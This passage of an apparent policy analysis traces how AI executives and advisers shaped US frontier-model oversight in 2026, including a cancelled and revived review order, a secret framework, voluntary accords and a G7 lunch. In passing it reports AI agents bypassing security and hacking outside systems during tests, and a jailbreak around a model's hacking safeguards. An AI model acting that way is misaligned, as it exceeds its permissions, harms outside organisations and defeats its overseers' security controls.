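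The draft that came out of these arguments was mild. Developers could choose to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release, so that agencies could find dangerous abilities and repair vulnerable systems first. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein favoured the order. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), they described it as about as modest as federal action on these models could be, but conceded that three months is a real drawback in a fast-moving race. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which supports voluntary testing, had pointed out that developers released six models in one recent three-month span, and it was unclear whether the government had the staff to review so many.

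### From Tuesday to Thursday

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, coordinated White House policy on AI and crypto as Trump's "czar" until he stepped down in late March. He continued to advise the president from outside, and the officials who wrote the order briefed him on it much as they would have briefed a colleague. Published reports support the following sequence of events.

- On Tuesday 19 May the White House shared a draft with companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Earlier that week Sacks had told officials that he could live with the order but wanted a shorter review, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report.
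- On Wednesday the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. Officials were still discussing details, and one person expected the companies to commit to roughly two weeks' early access, according to The Daily Record's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026).
- On Wednesday night Sacks began to object that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, took this from a senior White House official.
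- On Thursday morning Sacks telephoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", the same official said.
- About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, the White House called it off.
- Early that afternoon Trump told reporters that he had postponed the signing "because I didn't like what I was seeing", according to CBS News' *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order*. Cai and colleagues put his remarks in the morning.
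- Later in the afternoon Trump spoke by telephone to executives including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He then told his staff that the order could not move forward, according to one of the Post's sources.

Sacks raised several objections to the order with Trump, and the officials who had drafted it had answers to most of them. He said reviews would slow American companies and let China win the AI race. They replied that without reviews, China could use the new models to attack the United States. Sacks also feared delays to small updates, but the officials said the order would not cause them. He warned that a later president could abuse the system, and they answered that Trump's order would not bind a later president anyway.

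That last answer is legally correct but doesn't address part of the worry. A future president would find it easier to make a review compulsory if the staff, the tests and the habit of submitting models already existed. Sacks said on his podcast that month that "doomers", his word for people who fear disaster from AI, were using Mythos to build "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington".

### Who changed Trump's mind

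The Post reported that calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign, and cited three people for the executives' warnings. But its own source on the sequence of events placed the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg after the decision to postpone. Musk called the story false. He wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's call, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

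Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* contradicts both men by placing all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor also reported that the three persuaded the White House, and added that Musk and others had worked through sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. In that case, Musk could have opposed the order without calling Trump beforehand. Musk himself may not have known what the order contained, as he said, but the White House had briefed representatives of his company xAI that week.

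If the Post's sequence of events is right, neither executive caused the postponement, though their calls may have turned a delay into a refusal. The evidence that Sacks intervened is stronger. Cai and colleagues cited a senior White House official and two other people, the Post described his intervention independently, and no report carried a denial from him. However, all of these sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one newspaper. Officials surprised by the decision also had a reason to blame an outsider, since otherwise they would have had to admit that they had misjudged the president.

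Axios offered a different main reason. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Trump partly supported this account the next day. "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself," he said in the interview reported by Burns, Miller and Haslett in *Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*. But Trump also disliked regulation on Wednesday, when the White House sent out the invitations, so his dislike alone cannot explain why he changed course on Thursday. He may not have looked closely at the draft until then. Or he may already have been reluctant, and Sacks told him what he was ready to hear. The second explanation fits more of the reports.

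Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg had also said they could not come at such short notice, and four people told Cai and colleagues that this contributed to the delay. Trump may not have wanted a ceremony with the executives' deputies. That would be a reason to choose another day but not to change the text, and Trump's own explanation was about the text.

### A divided industry

Sacks took "industry concerns" to Trump, but the industry did not agree on the order. OpenAI supported it, according to a Semafor source familiar with the matter. The week before, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters that the company believed in working with the government on safety. Kahn reported that Anthropic had also indicated support. A senior White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the review, according to The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House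 over AI regulation*.

At the same time, industry officials had pressed the White House to cut the 90-day review to 14 days, three people told Cai and colleagues, who did not name the companies. They may have included OpenAI or Anthropic, since a company could back the order and still want a much shorter wait. One industry source also asked Axios why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws, which other agencies usually handle, and whether a 90-day review would stop companies from letting allied governments test a model. The concern about allied testing proved reasonable in September, when the White House held up British testing of new American models.

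Commercial interests may account for some of the disagreement. Anthropic was already limiting Mythos to selected partners, and OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.5 in a similar way, so a review before wider release would have disrupted their plans less than those of a company that wanted to launch at once. They also had more to gain from settled rules. The White House had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies but had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's programme, although GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in British government tests. A written process might have treated the two rivals alike.

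### The draft and the order of 2 June

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order over the following days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not delay an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Senior officials met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by telephone. Trump decided that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review, approved the order that night and signed it on Tuesday.

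Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the whole May draft. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats it almost word for word.

| | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | Up to 90 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before the same point |
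| Who sets up the review | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, consulting White House officials and the head of the national standards institute | The same bodies, now also consulting the commerce secretary, whose department includes the standards institute |
| Which models | Those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, as the NSA's director decides | The same |
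| What is voluntary | All of the developers' part, with a clause against compulsory licensing | The same, with the same clause |

In both the draft and the signed order, the window ends when the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, although most reports described it as the time before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to these partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have had it from 3 June under the draft. Under the signed order, the government gets it from 2 August at the earliest, still 60 days before the public. A developer that hands over its model only a week before the partners get it also complies with the order.

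Sacks got credit for more than the texts support. A source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that he had secured the 30-day limit, the voluntary form and a restriction to advanced models. Only the 30-day limit is new in the June text. The other two were already in the May draft, so they cannot have come from his call on 21 May, though he may have won them while officials were writing that draft. Sacks also praised the signed order for expressly forbidding a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), but the May draft, which he had helped to stop, forbade it in the same words.

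Anthropic and OpenAI also welcomed the order. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed it as well, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to FOX 13 News' *Trump's new AI executive order*.

### How much the lobbying changed

Two of the four questions have unusually clear answers here. The order was complete and in writing before the call, and only one important number in it changed afterwards. Trump cancelled the signing within hours of Sacks's reported call and accepted the lower number within twelve days. Nvidia's case is less clear because outsiders never saw a text from before Huang's meeting with Trump in July 2025.

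Before the text changed, journalists reported that the companies wanted 14 days, so their preference is also fairly clear. On the measure that Dür describes, the draft was 76 days from the industry's preferred number (90 − 14) and the final order was 16 days from it (30 − 14), for a score of 60 out of a possible 76. The practical gain was probably smaller, since the companies were expected to give only about two weeks' access even under the draft. Lowering the maximum mattered more as protection against a stricter official later on.

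Judgments of the outcome also depend on whose wishes are considered. Sacks had said early in the week that he could accept the order with a shorter review, and by that standard he got nearly everything he wanted. But Axios's source said that Sacks "hated it". If he wanted no order at all, he got his way for twelve days and then lost to Wiles and Bessent, who had the support of some of the largest AI companies. Those companies helped bring the order back, so it is misleading to describe the episode simply as a victory of the industry over the government.

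The case is weakest on the fourth question, about other causes. Trump was already inclined against regulation, so he might have demanded changes without hearing from anyone. The quarrel between departments may also have affected the text. The only other notable change gave the commerce secretary a formal role, and no report suggests that a company asked for it.

Pressure from voters does not explain the retreat. In a poll of Republicans that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 May, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, and the poll came out too late to affect the decision. But Kahn found the same unease about AI in many other polls, and that week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and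 more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Neither version of the order gave the government power to block models. Trump moved away from what these voters and activists wanted, which makes it more likely that Sacks or the companies caused the retreat.

### The framework of August 2026

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August the White House said they had finished on time, but it would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the threshold for covered models secret, but it does not classify the framework itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Their involvement was consistent with the order, which told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers"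 but did not tell them to consult anyone else outside the government on the design.

The next day, officials went through the framework at the White House with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The public knows its contents only through leaks. It reportedly covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose a risk to national security, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers are to submit models nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and even the developer's own staff have limited use of them. Developers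 had little apparent reason to ask for limits on their own staff, which suggests that officials did not simply adopt the companies' wishes.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The June order made no such exception. It is unclear who asked for the exemption or who gains from it. Developers of open models avoid a possible delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington, although a voluntary American review would probably not have reached them anyway.

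Critics with opposing views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thought the plan more burdensome than Biden's, called it a "de facto licensing regime". His complaint resembled Sacks's warning in May, and events had given it some support. Later in June the government had put export controls on two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another, all outside the voluntary process, which was not yet ready. A trade group representing some of the leading AI companies responded by asking for "a formal process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

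By September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish the framework, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. An established company that knows the conditions can plan a launch around them, while a smaller rival has to guess. Outsiders could compare the two versions of the order, but without the framework's text or its earlier draft, they cannot check what changed after the three companies commented.

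## Voluntary commitments at the White House, 2023 and 2026

The model review in Trump's June 2026 order depends on developers' consent, as some earlier American policy on AI safety did. In 2023 and again in September 2026, company heads met the president at a time of public alarm about AI, and the meetings were followed by voluntary commitments, public promises that companies are not legally required to keep. Both times, at least one of the executives was also publicly asking for binding rules. President Biden turned some of the 2023 promises into legal duties within months, but Trump has not done the same with those of 2026.

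### The meeting of May 2023 and the July commitments

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Satya Nadella of Microsoft at the White House, and Biden joined them briefly. According to the White House read-out, they discussed the need for companies to be more open about their systems, ways to check that the systems were safe, and protection against attackers. The read-out does not mention any requests from the companies.

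The companies made conflicting requests elsewhere. Twelve days after the meeting, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In June, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. A licensing agency would have required an act of Congress, which was not close to passing.

On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to:

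- test models before release, with outside experts as well as their own staff;
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made sound and images;
- publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
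- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

The list includes promises on every subject officials raised at the May meeting. But some of the promises required little of the companies. OpenAI, for example, had already hired outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before its release that March. The promises about particular models also applied only to future models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4.

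Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed up in September. The Biden administration also negotiated this second agreement, and many of its promises resembled the earlier ones, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

### From promises to an executive order, and back

When the White House announced the July commitments, it said it was also preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's later threshold for systemic risk, had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights and the results of safety tests.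 The order also required the Commerce Department to write guidance on testing models and labelling AI-made content.

Four of the eight commitments reappeared in the order in some form. The companies could hardly object to reporting test results when they had just promised to share such information. But officials were already drafting the order in July, so they might have imposed similar duties without the promises.

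Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the legal duties that Biden had based on the companies' promises. The companies had said that their promises would last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Under that wording, the promises remained in effect, although the administration that had asked for them had left office.

### Did the companies keep the 2023 promises?

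*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

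This method counts a lack of disclosure as failure. That is fair when a company promised to publish its models' limitations and published nothing, but less fair for the security of model weights, because a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how. The 17% figure is therefore weak evidence that the weights were insecure, but it does show how little outsiders could check.

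The scores also don't show whether the promises changed the companies' conduct. Showing that would require comparing it with their conduct before they signed, or with the conduct of similar companies that never did. OpenAI may have scored well partly because of things it was already doing.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Amodei asked for binding rules a week after Trump signed the June 2026 order. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to require tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei set out the proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello.

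In September he called for slower development. Kitson reported that leaders at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI also urged more caution. Concern had grown since July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had bypassed security during a test and tried to hack another company. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

A company might ask the government to slow it down because a developer that slows down alone is likely to lose customers and staff to its rivals, and rivals who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. A rule that binds everyone would solve both problems, and an exemption from antitrust law would solve the second.

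Sacks did not accept that the companies needed help. Saunders (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI politics, reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks replied to Amodei on 12 September that the companies were the frontier and should go ahead, and told them to stop pretending they needed permission. This is a good answer to a company that could slow down safely on its own, but it does not address the fear of being overtaken. Saunders added that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the developers wanted. The bill getting a House vote that week, however, concerned who pays for electricity infrastructure.

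The next day the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in two television interviews that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. He also wanted the companies' leaders to meet the president. Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump had no interest in worries about "dystopian risks", and thought agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year. Trump's adviser and Johnson had both said that the companies should handle AI safety themselves more than two weeks before the executives met Trump.

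### The dinner, the lunch and the accord

Amodei dined privately with Trump shortly before the group meeting. Reports differ on the day, and Kitson puts it on Sunday 27 September. Trump still opposed a slowdown. He told Fox News that weekend that the United States was about 18 months ahead of China and that he wanted to keep the lead. An agreement with China could in principle have met that concern, but Trump rejected that too, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

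On 29 September Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with a group that included Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson afterwards promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no bill, and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". When a reporter asked why the executives could be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

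The White House published the document that evening under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted much of the text. Under the commitment, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control.

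1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
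4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The text leaves open the possibility that these measures will one day become "laws or regulations".

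Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's leaders had joined the calls for caution and Bezos came to the lunch. Nvidia signed, although much of the accord has little to do with its main business of selling chips.

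Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its four layers gives a government agency anything to inspect. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat breaking a public promise as deceiving customers, but a promise of "robust" controls would be hard to enforce that way.

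The four layers resemble a listed company's checks on its accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, external auditors and a board committee. Financial auditors, however, work to standards that the company did not write, and they publish an opinion. Under the accord, the companies develop the standards together, and the auditors report to the board.

The fourth layer could still be useful. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* revealed on the day of the lunch that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives can't dismiss such warnings as easily if the staff who raise them report directly to independent directors. But directors also answer to shareholders, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing,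 which Basu also described, pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked that day whether companies approaching the largest listings in history would restrain themselves.

### What has been done under the accord

It is hard to see what the companies have done since, because signatories can appoint an auditor, receive a damning report and keep it private without breaking any of the four published layers. It is also unclear whether any of them has hired an auditor or formed a board committee because of the accord, since some may already have had similar arrangements.

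On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is unclear whether the force will check that the companies keep their promises.

Amodei and Sacks, who had argued in public two weeks earlier, still disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks regarded the job as done.

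### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had this access to Trump while it was fighting his administration in court. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

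Anthropic challenged the decision with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If Kitson's date is right, Amodei dined with Trump two days after losing that case and signed the accord two days after the dinner. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

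The dinner and the lunch therefore did not end the dispute in the following weeks. The case also makes Amodei's signature harder to interpret. A company that wants the government to lift a damaging label has a reason to appear beside the president and accept a mild document. Amodei may just as easily have signed because the accord was better than nothing, or because Anthropic was already doing most of what it demanded.

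### Amodei's proposal for binding law

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for all frontier AI developers. The law would require them to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing, and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block a training run it judged too risky.

The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer would use a model much stronger than its predecessor to help build the next one. The delay would give people time to find faults in the model before it influenced its successor. Amodei does not support a general pause.

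Of these measures, the accord clearly resembles only outside testing, and only partly, because its auditors check the company's controls and need not test the models themselves. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks, on the president's side, dismissed it as "regulatory capture".

Trump's opposition could block a bill even if Congress wants to act. Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the Congress elected in November have shown support for strict AI rules, but that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and sees the threat of a veto as a chance to get lighter rules. Amodei would probably have to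 accept a weaker law than the one he outlined, or wait for another president.

### Do promises delay law or prepare it?

Johnson's remarks on 29 September give some support to the suspicion that promises delay law. When asked about legislation, he praised the industry's principles. But the Senate's main effort was in trouble before the lunch. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they could not agree how far it should go. The negotiators were Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Early on 29 September, hours before the lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported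 that the two were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election.

Later that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a different bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards.

| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Experts test models before release | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | A government board gets new models at least 45 days before release |
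| Who receives information | Governments, other companies and, in part, the public | A committee of the company's board | The government, which must hear of incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they pose an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | None | Binding |

Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, and Cruz refused it, so his objection does not show how a vote would have gone. Roll Call reported that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws as well. He did not argue that the accord had made a law unnecessary. The accord cannot have caused the standstill, though it may make it easier for Congress to leave the matter there. Warner said he would keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep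 pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The 2023 promises prepared the way for rules, but only for rules that a president could make alone, and Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The accord's mention of future "laws or regulations" means that promises could again lead to rules. At least one Republican senator, Thom Tillis, described self-imposed rules as a way of "getting the process started", and imagined a certification scheme like the international standards for quality management. The administration has shown no sign of wanting to go further. On the day of the accord, Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

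The best explanation for the 2026 accord is that it was the most a reluctant government would accept. Amodei asked for mandatory rules in June, a slowdown in September and a law again in November. Between those requests he had a private dinner and a seat at the president's table, but the accord was close to what Johnson had recommended before either meeting. Amodei may have won particular clauses, such as the outside auditor or the mention of future laws, but nobody outside the talks can tell without earlier drafts.

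The explanation does not fit every signatory. Huang showed no sign of wanting binding safety rules, and Zuckerberg had reportedly warned Trump in May against even a voluntary review, although Meta disputed the timing of that call. A promise without a law may have suited them better. The explanation also fits 2023 less well, because Biden wanted rules but Congress had none ready. His officials had signatures from seven companies about eleven weeks after the May 2023 meeting, much sooner than they could have got a law passed.

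## Chief executives at the G7 summit of June 2026, and Britain's plan for the G20

On 17 June 2026, three months before the White House lunch that produced the accord, several of the same executives had lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian-les-Bains, France. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind urged the leaders to agree on international standards for AI. For several of the leaders, it was more urgent to secure access to American AI, because the US government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models five days earlier.

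### The restriction on Anthropic's models

Anthropic had built Fable 5 on Mythos 5, adding safeguards to keep users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

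The government did not publish the directive, so Anthropic's description is the best evidence of what it ordered. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive was a letter to one company, although Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) calls it an executive order signed by Trump. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often sends private letters of this kind about chip exports to China, but had never sent one this broad.

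Officials told Anthropic that they knew of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge how serious it was.

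Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security. Others blamed the company's own warnings about Mythos. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a firm describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". If Girnus is right, Anthropic's warnings influenced the government, but in a way the company did not want.

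### What the other leaders wanted

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that the restriction showed the danger of relying on a few American suppliers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Two days later, three diplomatic sources described a possible exemption from the ban for a limited number of "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that these partners could be countries or companies, and that they could use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

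Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron, the host, discussed the options with Amodei. Merz said he hoped for close coordination with Washington, because the technology should be available to all countries.

In most of the earlier cases, a company wanted something from a head of government. At this summit, the heads of government also wanted access from the companies, but the companies could not promise it because only Trump's administration could lift the restriction. Altman told the leaders that OpenAI was American and would follow American law, according to Axios' *New global order*. Macron said he had pressed the case for access forcefully, Newsday (2026) reported.

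### The lunch and its precedent

Axios reported that Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. The twelve technology executives the French had invited also included Alexandr Wang of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere. Howard Lutnick, whose department had sent the directive, also attended, as did Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio.

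Altman also met one-on-one with many of the leaders, who told him repeatedly that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Amodei, Altman and Wang each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, sitting where a visiting president or prime minister would normally sit.

Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, says this was only the second time in the group's 52 years that leaders met company heads in a formal summit session. The first was at Deauville in 2011, when another French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, invited the leaders of internet companies. The Évian session dealt only with AI, and Kirton thought none of the G7 leaders was an expert on it.

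Companies usually approach the G7 through a business group that gives leaders written recommendations, which outsiders can later compare with the summit's declarations. The executives at Évian instead spoke to leaders in private. OpenAI held a press briefing, but most other accounts came from anonymous sources. The public record may therefore overrepresent OpenAI's ideas, and it contains little of what the leaders said in reply.

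### Three proposals for international standards

Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Altman proposed an international forum to set accepted standards for testing models, provide impartial analysis of their abilities and risks, and help countries cooperate. Amodei's plan was closer to a security alliance. According to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), he wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and threats such as bioterrorism, and to exclude China.

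Altman left unclear who would lead the forum and who could join. His chief lobbyist, Lehane, told reporters afterwards that the United States would lead it and that it would be for "democratic countries". According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Lehane also said that common standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Macron and Merz wanted that access, and it would also protect the companies' sales abroad. An agreed test might make it harder for Washington to withdraw a model that had passed.

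All three executives told the leaders to act quickly. Amodei said AI models would be better than humans at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis said three to five. *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* cites people familiar with the talks who said nobody at the lunch directly mentioned the restriction on Anthropic. Amodei perhaps came closest when he urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". The leaders who cared most about access may have preferred to raise it with Trump in private.

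### No binding decisions, and no sign of the body

*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments. G7 leaders pledged closer coordination on frontier AI, and Macron predicted progress on access within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said the United States was leading China.

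CNBC's sources said Carney agreed at the lunch that the United States could lead on standards, but he would not comment publicly. The reported agreement does not necessarily contradict his warning three days earlier, because Canada could accept American leadership on how to test models and still want to buy them from more than one country.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. The timing fits Macron's prediction, so pressure from allies may have helped. But Anthropic had been arguing its own case with officials since the first evening, and it is unclear what changed their minds. In July the Commons science committee said the episode showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, MLex reported.

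The standards body has made no visible progress. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The G20 is a larger group of major economies that includes China and Russia, so this was not a formal refusal of a standards body for democracies. But a US-led body would need an American government that wants to lead it. Under the White House accord later that month, the companies agreed to set standards together, without the other governments that had heard their proposals at Évian.

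### Burnham's four principles

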